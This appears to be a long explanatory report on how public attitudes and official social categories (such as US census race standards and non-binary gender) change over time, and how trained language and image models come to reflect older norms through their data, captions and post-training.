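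Opinion about same-sex relations has changed more, and it has also reversed direction at times. In the General Social Survey's *homosex* question, 70% of those who gave an opinion in 1976 said sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. That share rose to 78% in 1987 before falling to 29% in 2022 (again in raw counts). Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for legal same-sex marriage at 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 65% in May 2026. After 2022, support fell from 55% to 37% among Republicans and stayed at 87% among Democrats. Because the national figure of 65% matches neither party, a standard based on "what Americans think" has to specify a population as well as a date.

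A standard based on public attitudes also needs to specify which attitude it means. According to YouGov, two-thirds of Americans in 2015 thought the country was ready for a woman president, and by October 2025 fewer than half did. But 54% still hoped to see one in their lifetime. Many people seem to have lowered their expectations of other voters without changing what they want.

### The long attitude series

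The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tracked attitudes on several topics using millions of tests that volunteers took on the website Project Implicit. Explicit attitudes are the preferences people report on a scale from −3 to 3, where zero means no preference between two groups. The website measures implicit attitudes with implicit association tests, which pair each group with good and bad words. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022), the fourth paper in their series, they report that explicit bias fell by between 22% (on age) and 98% (on race) from 2007 to 2020. Implicit bias fell by 65% on sexuality and by about a quarter on race and skin tone, but hardly changed on age, disability and body weight.

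The trend then reversed. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) analysed 2.5 million new American responses from 2021 to 2024 and found that both implicit and explicit bias had increased on all seven topics they tracked. They had forecast from earlier data that implicit bias on sexuality would fall a further 44%, but it rose by 9%. Most months were still within the forecast's widest margin of error, but anyone who had set a standard by extending the earlier trend would have got it wrong.

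The percentages can mislead because many of the starting values were close to zero. Explicit bias on race rose by 79%, but the score only went from −0.04 to −0.01. On average, respondents in 2021 reported a very slight preference for Black people, and by 2024 they reported almost none. Charlesworth and colleagues count this as an increase in bias against Black people because the score moved in that direction. Someone who treated the scale's zero as neutral could say that respondents had become less biased. The change is tiny, but it shows that even measuring attitudes requires choosing a neutral point.

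The overall increase on sexuality was just as small, at 0.01 points on the explicit scale, but conservatives and liberals moved in opposite directions. Conservatives went from 0.82 to 1.11, further towards preferring straight people, while liberals went from −0.38 to −0.45, further towards preferring gay people. On race, both groups moved slightly in the same direction. Younger respondents had led the earlier decline in bias, but their bias on sexuality and race now rose the fastest.

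Visitors to Project Implicit aren't a representative sample, and about two-thirds are women. The researchers weighted the responses to keep the mix of ages, politics and other characteristics constant, so a change in who visited probably doesn't explain the turn. Their explanation, which involves the pandemic, economic insecurity and political hostility, is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the data.

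### How a threshold can move without anyone noticing

All these surveys record opinions, and people may know when their opinions have changed. But someone who sorts comments into "offensive" and "acceptable" can change what they count as offensive without noticing.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* that people can broaden a concept when examples of it become rare. Participants saw a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. For some participants, the researchers made blue dots rarer as the series went on, and these participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to be consistent. In further experiments, people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening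 faces became rare, and to reject harmless research proposals once unethical ones became rare.

If people who label comments do the same, successful moderation will look less successful than it is. Suppose annotators flag 100 of 1,000 comments as offensive, and a new filter then removes 80 comments of that kind before the annotators see the next 1,000. By the old threshold, they should flag 20. But if they also flag 50 milder comments they would once have let through, the total is 70, and the company reports a 30% improvement instead of 80%. This can happen without any change in the annotators' moral principles, because they now see fewer terrible comments to compare the mild ones with.

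Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, found that the effect reversed when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. With that feedback, they became less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets were rare. Whether a comment is offensive has no correct answer in the way that whether a dot is blue does, but a company could mix in reference comments with agreed labels to hold annotators to a fixed threshold. A shift within one laboratory session may also have little to do with shifts in a society over decades.

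The psychologist Nick Haslam described the slower kind of change in *Concept Creep* (2016). He argued that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, had expanded to cover both new kinds of case and milder ones. "Bullying", for example, came to include messages sent online. "Prejudice" once mainly meant open hostility, and psychologists now also use it for subtle or unconscious attitudes.

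Critics object that the word "creep" makes a concept's expansion sound like a mistake. A concept can expand because people have learned that something does more harm than they thought, or because victims nobody used to listen to can now complain. In those cases the old threshold was wrong and the new one is an improvement. Haslam presents the idea as a description and allows that the expansion has benefits as well as costs, but the name does tend to imply that the expansion is bad.

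Concepts of harm don't always become milder. *Have the Concepts of "Anxiety" and "Depression" Been Normalized or Pathologized?* (Xiao, Baes and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Haslam, found that the words used around "anxiety" and "depression" became more severe over decades of psychology abstracts and general writing. The researchers had expected them to become milder.

When annotators flag more than they used to, their labels alone can't show why. They may have learned something about harm, changed their moral views, or lost their sense of the old threshold because bad examples became rare. The first two could justify a new standard, but the third gives no reason to prefer the new threshold to the old one.

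### When labels and tests age

Developers pay people to label comments as toxic or harmless, and they rely on those labels for years. They train a classifier to imitate the judgements, then use it to filter training data or score the output of other models. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives "no harmful bias" as an example of an underspecified instruction, because what counts as "harmful" and as "bias" depends on the context. Even if the rule never changes, a classifier trained on old labels applies it according to what its annotators considered harmful or biased when they labelled the data.

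Several studies have measured how well classifiers work on text written later than their training data. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) tested a model that detects hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. They found that its performance depended heavily on how close in time its training examples were to the posts it classified. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Mali Jin, Yida Mu and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on older posts did significantly worse on later ones, in more than one language.

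The problem persists in language models newer than those classifiers. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on evolving hate speech. The results didn't match the models' results on standard, fixed benchmarks, so a good benchmark score was weak evidence that a model could handle newer language.

A classifier can lose accuracy on new posts even if moral judgement hasn't changed, because new posts contain new slang, new targets and references to recent events. For example, it can fail on a slur coined last year even if everyone agrees about how bad the slur is. These studies are therefore better evidence of changes in wording and subject matter than of changes in what people find offensive.

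Updating the classifier can make new scores incomparable with old ones. Researchers have often used Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, to evaluate language models, and its developers retrain it from time to time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a newer version to rescore the models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and the order of the models changed. A researcher who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the update to Perspective.

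Retraining a toxicity classifier is reasonable, because a frozen one would keep enforcing old judgements. But a toxicity score needs a version and a date, just as a workforce figure does. Bias benchmarks with an answer key need them too. A test that takes its targets from 2017 labour statistics will gradually become a measure of how well a model matches the 2017 workforce rather than the current one. If it covers only women and men, it will also miss people whom later surveys count separately.

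Developers also retire tests that no longer seem useful, much as pollsters drop questions. Even after every model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark of crude stereotypes, it would still be worth running occasionally, because retraining can bring an old fault back and public agreement about what counts as a crude stereotype may not last.

To find out whether judgement itself has changed, researchers could ask new annotators to relabel old comments. Suppose annotators flagged 100 of 1,000 comments in 2018, and a new group flags 130 of the same comments in 2026. New slang can't explain the difference, because the comments are identical. Some of their words may have become more insulting since 2018, which researchers could test by replacing those words with current neutral ones and asking again. The new annotators might also be younger or more liberal, so researchers would have to match or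 weight the two groups, as Charlesworth and colleagues did with visitors to their website. Any remaining difference would be a reasonable estimate of how far the threshold had moved, but it wouldn't show whether the threshold should have moved.

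## What happens when the social categories themselves change?

Old and new labels can be compared only if both groups of annotators chose from the same list of categories. An Egyptian American is White under the race categories the US government adopted in 1977, but Middle Eastern or North African under those it adopted in 2024. If annotators labelled the same pictures with each list, they could count fewer white people with the 2024 list even if they judged everyone's background the same way both times.

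Every count of representation depends on a list of social categories like this one. Bommasani and Liang use the same three groups as Garg and colleagues (White, Hispanic and Asian) to measure racial bias, so their results can't show how strongly a text links a profession with Black people. As with the newspaper's lottery, the same result can be neutral under one set of categories and skewed under another.

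### The American list

The US census has asked about race in some form since 1790, but the current system of categories dates from 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal statistics, set minimum categories for every federal agency. It did so largely because the government needed consistent data to enforce new civil rights laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes the two revisions since then.

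| Standard | Racial categories | Hispanic origin | Equal share for each listed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Separate | 25% |
| 1997 | As in 1977, but with Asian and Pacific Islander split, making five | Separate | 20% |
| 2024 | The five from 1997, plus Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) and Hispanic or Latino | Part of the same list | About 14% |

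Each new group shrinks the equal shares, so pictures that met a parity target under one list can miss it under the next. Suppose a set of 100 pictures shows 20 people from each of the five races on the 1997 list, which is exact parity. If none of them counts as Hispanic or MENA, the same set is 0.57 away from parity under the 2024 list, by the summed distance used earlier.

The government also changed its position on who should classify people. In 1977 it put people of mixed ancestry in whichever category "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". Since 1997 it has preferred to let people classify themselves.

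Many people couldn't find a census category that described them. In 2020, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race", according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024). The revision therefore merged the race and ethnicity questions and made "Hispanic or Latino" a complete answer. It also separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White", a change OMB had left for further research in 1997 because people couldn't agree on how to define the group. OMB calls all its categories "sociopolitical constructs" and says they don't define race biologically or genetically.

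Defining the new group is still difficult. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026) estimates that the group had 3.1 million members in 2024 based on stated ancestry alone, or 5.2 million if birthplace, language, family relationships and race also count. In a population of about 340 million, a proportional target would be 0.9% or 1.5%, depending on the definition.

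The 2024 standard is in force, but much of the government doesn't use it yet. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that its provisions "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies more time. They now have until September 2029 to change their forms, and the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. Some agencies have already switched, but in May 2026 the Census Bureau stopped preparing to switch its largest survey, the American Community Survey, as Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports.

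In September the bureau went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The public sent nearly 150,000 comments on the proposed rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Axios journalist Russell Contreras (2026) notes in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the American Community Survey could still ask, so national figures wouldn't disappear. Grossi (2026) writes in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* that a separate proposal would end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of roughly 50 million workers. Household surveys could still show who works in which job, but researchers would lose a large second source to check them against.

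### France has no list to revise

In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may not process personal data that reveal people's racial or ethnic origins, even indirectly. It added that any official classification by race would violate the constitution. *Ethnic-based statistics*, a page by the national statistics institute INSEE, explains what the law still allows. Surveys can ask where people were born and what nationality they had at birth, and some ask the same about their parents. Less often, they ask about a "feeling of belonging".

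With a large enough survey, statisticians could work out what share of French doctors are immigrants or the children of immigrants, but not what share are black. A doctor whose grandparents came from Senegal, but whose parents were born French in France, would look the same in these data as one whose family had lived in Brittany for centuries.

Even the question about parents' birthplace is contentious. The census first included it in 2025, and about 80% of people answered it although it was optional, according to The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace*. A group of unions and charities called the question dangerous. One of them, the League of Human Rights (LDH), argues in its *Recensement de la population* (2026) that nobody has said which anti-discrimination policies need the answers. It also worries about who might read the forms as they pass through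 town halls.

A developer would have to guess at a proportional racial target for "a French doctor", or borrow figures from a country that counts differently. Defenders of the French approach could reply that a neutral system shouldn't have racial targets. But an image generator still has to draw somebody, and no one can show that it draws every doctor as white unless someone is allowed to label the pictures by race.

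### The effect of one new group

Suppose an image generator makes 100 pictures of people, and 48 show men, 48 show women and 4 show non-binary people, whose gender is not exclusively male or female. An auditor who counts only men and women finds exactly as many of one as of the other. The result changes once non-binary people are on the list. (The population figures here are made up.)

| Reference | Men | Women | Non-binary people | Distance |
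|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 50% | 50% | Left out | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.29 = 0.59 |
| Population | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.06 |

The longer list increases the deviation from the parity target about ten times as much as the deviation from the proportional one. Non-binary people appear far less often than equal thirds would require, but four times as often as their share of the population would.

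If an output matched its target exactly before the list grew from *k* groups to *k* + 1, and it contains nobody from the new group, it now misses a parity target by 2/(*k* + 1) and a proportional target by 2*q*, where *q* is the new group's share of the population. Going from two genders to three, with *q* at 1%, gives 0.67 for parity and 0.02 for proportionality. The proportional target is more stable whenever the new group is smaller than an equal share, as newly recognised groups usually are. Hispanic people would be an exception on a list of seven groups. They were about 19% of the US population in 2020, so adding them as the seventh group would move a proportional target by 0.38 and a parity target by only 0.29.

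This stability has a drawback, because a generator can score better by leaving out a small group than by including it slightly too often. A generator that drew 50 men, 50 women and no non-binary people would be 0.02 from the population figures, closer than the one that drew four. An auditor can guard against this by also checking whether each group ever appears, but that takes many pictures. A generator that drew non-binary people exactly 1% of the time would still produce none in about 37% of batches of 100, and batches would need about 300 pictures to reduce that to 5%.

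Equal thirds, however, would be a strange goal. Few people who want image generators to include non-binary people think a third of all doctors should be non-binary. Equal shares seemed natural for two groups because women and men are each about half of the population, but that reasoning doesn't apply when more groups are added.

### What a picture can't show

The example assumed that the auditor could tell which four people were non-binary. Os Keyes, in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), criticised automatic gender recognition, software that is meant to make such judgements from photographs or videos. Its developers have proposed uses such as controlling who may enter a building. Keyes read 58 research papers. They treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher says facial recognition models perpetuate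 discrimination against trans people*. Of those that focused specifically on gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical. Software built this way has no correct answer for a non-binary person and will misgender some trans people. Better cameras or more training data won't fix this, because the fault is in the labels.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to generated pictures. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that software can't misgender a person who doesn't exist. A generated doctor has no gender identity, only a gender that viewers perceive, and an auditor who wants to show that a model's doctors mostly "look like men" has to estimate that perceived gender. This seems a good defence of counting perceived women and men, but it doesn't help much with non-binary people, who have no single look for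 viewers to perceive.

Auditors have mostly given up on measuring non-binary representation in images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people in a large collection of web images, uses only "male" and "female" because visual cues are a poor guide to anything else, and acknowledges that this adds to the erasure of non-binary people. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), researchers sorted 15,000 pictures from six generators into male and female by hand and found no androgynous figures. That is good evidence that the models draw men and women with exaggerated sexual characteristics, but it can't establish that none of the people was non-binary, since many non-binary people look like men or women to a stranger. A developer who wanted 1% of pictures to be recognisably non-binary would first have to decide what non-binary people look like, which would be likely to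 create a stereotype. Non-binary characters are easier to identify in written stories, because the text can state their gender.

Race has a similar problem, and many auditors measure skin tone instead. Nizam and Davis argue that skin tone is visible in a picture, while race depends on social context and can't be reliably inferred from appearance. Their software finds the face, computes an angle from the colour of the skin and converts it to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which comes from dermatology. They also checked their results against the newer, ten-tone Monk scale. Measuring skin tone can reveal a preference for lighter skin within a racial group, which a count by race would miss.

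Counting by skin type also misses other differences in appearance. People from Lebanon, Mexico and Korea can have the same skin type, so a generator could cover all six types without ever drawing anyone who looked Korean. Adding MENA to the official list matters a great deal to a count by race but doesn't affect a count by skin type.

Pictures and population figures are also hard to compare because most American race statistics record what people say about themselves, while labels on pictures record how they look to somebody else. When applicants for food aid didn't state their race, officials could once record it by looking at them. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) banned this practice from February 2024, arguing that ending it would reduce errors, but proposed lifting the ban fifteen months later in a Federal Register notice (2025). If officials get people's race wrong when they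 see them in person, annotators looking at small photographs will too.

### When people respond to their labels

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that classifying people differs from classifying things like quarks because people can find out how they have been classified and react to it. They may embrace the category, resist it or start to act as they think its members should. The category then no longer fits them as it did, and experts revise it. Hacking called this "looping", notably in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995).

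Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis became common in the 1970s and 1980s, patients and therapists learned from books and television what it was supposed to look like. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and therapists came to expect large numbers. On this view, a classifier can change what it classifies, so a list of categories that was accurate at first may become inaccurate because people use it.

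Recorded answers can also change without looping, because the form has changed. In 2015 the Census Bureau tested different forms on a sample of 1.2 million homes. When the form had no MENA box, 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White. When it had one, 79.0% chose White and 12.6% chose MENA. People's identities had no time to change, so the difference came from the form. On a larger scale, the share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and Contreras reports that the bureau attributes a substantial part of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. A target for multiracial people based on the 2010 figure would have been badly out of date ten years later, mostly or partly because of these changes in method.

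The campaign for a MENA category is closer to what Hacking meant. People whom the government counted as White objected to the label and organised against it, and the government eventually changed it.

Image generators might start loops too. Suppose a popular one always draws non-binary people as young and thin, with short dyed hair. Some non-binary people might adopt the look so that others recognise them, and some people who don't have it might decide the word doesn't describe them. Photographs tagged "non-binary" would come to resemble the generated ones, and an auditor comparing the two would conclude that the generator had become more accurate. This is speculation, but it is a reason to be careful about using recent photographs as a reference.

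### Who should decide the list?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a clinic registration form that asks about gender and race. The chatbot has to offer a set of options for each question, and people disagree about which options are neutral.

Some think a system should adopt a new category as soon as the people it describes are using it. For them, a neutral form lets patients describe themselves in their own terms, so it would include "non-binary" and "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) whether or not the government does. Waiting for the government can take a long time. OMB first put off the MENA category in 1997, and most federal forms still don't have it. Meanwhile, a group that isn't on the list can't show that it is being treated badly. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) tested three language models in August 2024, all of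 them now old. The models wrote more negatively about non-binary and bisexual people and focused on their hardships. A test that covered only men and women would have missed this.

It is hard to know whom to listen to when adopting new categories early. When OMB asked for comments on the MENA category, several people wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. But in the Census Bureau's test, only 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and none of the Somalis chose MENA. A chatbot that followed the commenters would have put most of these respondents in a group they didn't choose for themselves. Ostrow and Lopez also admit that their list is incomplete, since it leaves out "pansexual", "gender fluid" and "two spirit", among others.

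Others would follow official statistics. A neutral form would then use the relevant government's current categories, and a neutral set of pictures would match the figures for those categories. One advantage is the research behind official categories. Before the 2024 revision, the government re-interviewed about 75,000 of its test cases to learn how people preferred to identify, and it read more than 20,000 public comments. An AI company is unlikely to do as much to choose the categories for a form. Official lists also come with dates and population figures, which a proportional target needs.

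But official lists are political too. In its Project 2025 agenda, the Heritage Foundation said conservatives were concerned that Biden-era changes to the race questions could skew the data to help progressives. The current administration wants to ban the census from asking about sexual orientation. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to recognise only two sexes, whereas Canada published census figures for non-binary people in 2022. A chatbot that followed official categories would give one form to a clinic in Detroit and another to a clinic across the border in Windsor, and it might have to change the Detroit form after an election. For race, it would also have to choose between the 2024 standard and the older questions that many federal surveys still use.

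A third group objects that some new categories are claims in a dispute, so a system that adopts one takes a side. Someone who believes that there are only two sexes, and that a form should record sex, will see "non-binary" as an assertion about what gender is. Some Afro-Latino commenters objected to the merged race question because it implied that "Hispanic" is a race. Some people reject racial categories altogether. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) says the count "should be colorblind", and Mandapat's *Counting Race* (2025) notes that Americans differ on whether the government should ask about race at all. On this view, a neutral form asks only what the clinic needs to know, leaves a blank space where people dispute the options, or alerts the clinic to the dispute.

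That is often good advice, but it can't justify keeping a list just because it is old. Counting Lebanese Americans as White was also a claim, and many of them disputed it. A blank space also only postpones the problem, because somebody eventually has to sort the answers to count them.

The three camps might disagree less if they separated three decisions that are often confused: whether to use a word for people who want it, whether to count them as a group, and what share of the results they should have. A clinic can offer "non-binary" on its form without expecting a third of its patients to choose it. An auditor can report how often a model writes about non-binary characters, and how it describes them, before anyone agrees on how many there should be.

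## Why do trained models carry old norms, and how far behind are they?

When a chatbot drafts a clinic's registration form, it writes the options that its training made most probable, normally without consulting a census bureau or a patients' group. If most of the forms it learned from offered only "male" and "female", it will tend to offer the same two. Old norms can get into a new model this way without anyone at the company choosing them.

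The size of the lag is less certain. A September 2026 study estimates that four recent models are 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest surveys, but some of that gap may come from the study's method.

### What prediction can't tell apart

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), the computational linguist Philip Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from training these models to predict real text. Developers usually score the predictions by cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and a lower score is better.

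Suppose that in the training text "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that gives the two words equal probabilities has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 has a lower loss, 0.33, so training pushes the model towards 0.9. The loss doesn't measure whether the pattern is fair or still holds.

Resnik compares three statements about nurses that are all true in the United States today: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The second just happens to be true, and nobody minds if you use it to guess who is a nurse. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who took the women in dresses for nurses, and not the men in suits, would cause offence, even though the statistics support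 the guess. A language model learns all three as patterns of which words appear together. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society has divided work, but the text doesn't label the patterns with their causes.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan anticipated this in 2017, when they measured associations between words in word embeddings and concluded that "text corpora contain recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019). Some imprints were morally neutral, such as attitudes to flowers and insects, some were objectionable attitudes to race or gender, and some recorded which careers and first names women and men had. An accurate imprint of the period when the text was written can still mislead about the present.

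Resnik also suggests measuring the harmful part of a bias. You compare a system's output when it can use everything in the input with its output when you withhold the information it ought not to use. If the party guest's guesses change once they can't see who is a woman, the size of the change measures the harm. (The printed formula takes the inverse of this difference, which would give the worst possible score to a guest who ignored sex. Resnik presumably means the difference itself.) Someone still has to decide what to withhold, and people would have decided that differently in 1960.

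Resnik's claim that models have no basis for telling the three statements apart is the weakest part of the argument. People also object to stereotypes in advice columns, novels and angry letters. They tell readers not to assume that the woman at the party is a nurse, and models learn from that writing too. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference when asked, but replies that its answer needn't match the associations it uses elsewhere. Resnik also admits to having no proof that models fail to encode the distinction. I'd conclude only that learning to predict text doesn't specifically train a model to distinguish these patterns, or to treat an outdated one differently from a current one.

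### Models tuned on old novels

If models take their norms from text, training them on text from different periods should produce different answers. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, using 593 novels from the bestseller lists of 1950 to 2019. They made seven copies of each of three existing language models and trained each copy further on the novels of a single decade. Every copy completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers. These are some of the results for Llama 3 70B.

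| Novels from | CEO is a woman | Woman's partner is a woman | Vandal of a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 48% |

In the first column, the share of women in leadership rose from 8% to 22% but fell twice along the way, though the paper's summary describes it as a progressive increase. The figures come from one prompt with 50 answers per decade, so the rise is from four answers to eleven. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

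A bigger problem is that the term "CEO" doesn't appear in the 1950s novels. Madhusudan and colleagues count this as a strength of their method, because analysing the novels' words alone couldn't answer the question. But the 1950s copy must have got its idea of a CEO partly from its original training, on much newer text. The choice of model also made a large difference. Averaged over the seven decades, women were 10% of the CEOs for Llama and 26% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a wider gap than the one between Llama's first and last decades. The paper concludes that the biases come from the books rather than the models, but these figures suggest that both matter.

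The study is still evidence that fewer than a hundred novels can shift what a model assumes about people, without any instruction about norms. It also shows that newer text isn't always fairer. The association between Muslims and vandalism was strongest in the latest decade, and the share of mathematicians whom Llama described as Black fell from 28% with the 1950s novels to 6% with the 2010s novels.

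### When the output is more skewed than the data

A model can also exaggerate what it learned. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied this in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Its main finding is that most of the apparent amplification comes from an unfair comparison. In the best-known example of bias amplification, which comes from this paper, women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only about 10% of the engineers the model drew. Smith and colleagues' survey repeats these figures as a case of amplification.

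They measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

For engineers, this is 40 − 25, or 15 points. But many captions in the training data mention the person's gender, whereas the test prompts deliberately don't. Women appeared in 40% of the engineer pictures whose captions had a gender word, but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't.

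For example, suppose 25 of 100 training pictures of engineers show women, and 20 of those 25 have captions with a gender word, such as "female engineer". Of the 75 pictures of men, 30 have a gender word in the caption. The remaining 50 pictures, captioned without a gender word, show five women and 45 men. If the model draws women 10% of the time when asked for "an engineer", it is accurately reproducing the proportion in those 50 pictures.

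Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for up to 62 occupations, making the captions and prompts more alike each time.

| What they compared with the generated pictures | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Pictures from all captions naming the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that met both conditions | 4.35 points |
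| All captions naming the job, with the same captions as prompts | 0.68 points |

About two-thirds of the original gap disappears by the fourth row. The last row understates the model's amplification because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. When the researchers left those captions out, amplification was 2.05 points. So the model added some skew of its own, but much less than the engineer example implies.

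The captions themselves reflect a norm. They specified the gender of 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones, presumably because people mention what they find surprising. This could make a model lag behind even its own training data, because as women enter a trade, captions call them "female mechanics" and the plain word "mechanic" continues to refer mostly to men.

None of this helps someone who types "an engineer" and gets men in nine images out of ten. Measured against the workforce or an even split, the output is as skewed as before. The correction matters more to developers, who might achieve more by rewriting captions, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, than by looking for a fault in the model.

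An image generator's settings can also change how skewed its output is, as temperature does for a text model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only how already trained models turned noise into pictures. On simple test data, the same model could produce pictures that were more or less skewed than those it was trained on. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lawyers, men's share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. Beyond a certain point, more steps stopped improving the pictures but kept increasing the share of men. An audit that reports amplification without the settings is therefore incomplete.

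### Does post-training supply the missing distinction?

Companies rarely release a chatbot to the public after only this first stage of training. In a common form of post-training, human raters compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers of that kind. Raters can mark down an answer that treats every nurse as a woman, so this stage could in principle teach the distinction that prediction alone does not.

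Resnik doubts that training on human ratings solves this problem. Raters disagree about what is offensive, and developers choose both the raters and their instructions, so the process replaces the biases of many writers with those of a much smaller group. Norms also keep changing. Resnik's examples include the stigma of wearing glasses during the Great Depression, and handshakes, which went out of favour within weeks in 2020. Companies typically release new models several months to a year apart, so norms can change between releases.

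Developers also deliberately keep the model close to its starting point, because one that strays too far can produce gibberish that still earns a high reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the ideal result of this kind of training:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose raters' preferences give stories about male nurses a reward one point higher than stories about female nurses. Suppose also that stories about men get the same one-point advantage for another job, in which the original model already made 40% of the characters men.

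| β | Men, starting from 10% | Men, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 64% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |

A small β leaves the old skew visible, while a large one replaces it with the opposite skew. The value that produces an even split for nurses overshoots badly for the other job, because the formula multiplies the old odds instead of replacing them. Dierking and colleagues propose training towards a stated target distribution of views instead.

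Resnik also cites evidence that post-training can hide a bias without removing it. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models gave favourable descriptions of African Americans when asked directly, but still produced prejudiced judgements of people who wrote in African American dialect. If the same happens with outdated norms, a model could give modern answers to questions about women's careers but still write stories that reflect older assumptions.

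*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The study tested four models with publicly available weights, using the versions from before post-training. Each model labelled moral claims as true or false without learning from human labels. It started with a few random labels and kept revising them to make each one easier to predict from the others and to remove contradictions.

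To test for social bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. The original models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of the statements, and the post-trained chat versions in 9.85%. The method that looked for consistency among the models' own judgements reduced the error rate to 4.1%. This much larger improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on text leaves a model with nothing to build the distinction from.

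The test has weaknesses, though. Some statements can be read as descriptions of the world, such as one about the right of people from North Korea to leave their country. An answer of "false" may reflect what the government allows. All the models did better when the statement said that people *should* have a right, which fits this explanation. The correct answer is also the same for every group, so a method that rewards consistency has an advantage. The same method might just as easily make an old prejudice more consistent. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, which include some of the subjects where opinion has moved most.

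Resnik could also reply that how a model judges statements about rights reveals little about how it writes about nurses. Both could be right, because models may have learned to tell fair inferences from unfair ones but not apply that distinction unless made to.

Post-training can also make a model worse at telling values apart. Dierking and colleagues trained three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first, and always favoured the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of the training. With more training, the models got worse at answering from the other side when a prompt told them to.

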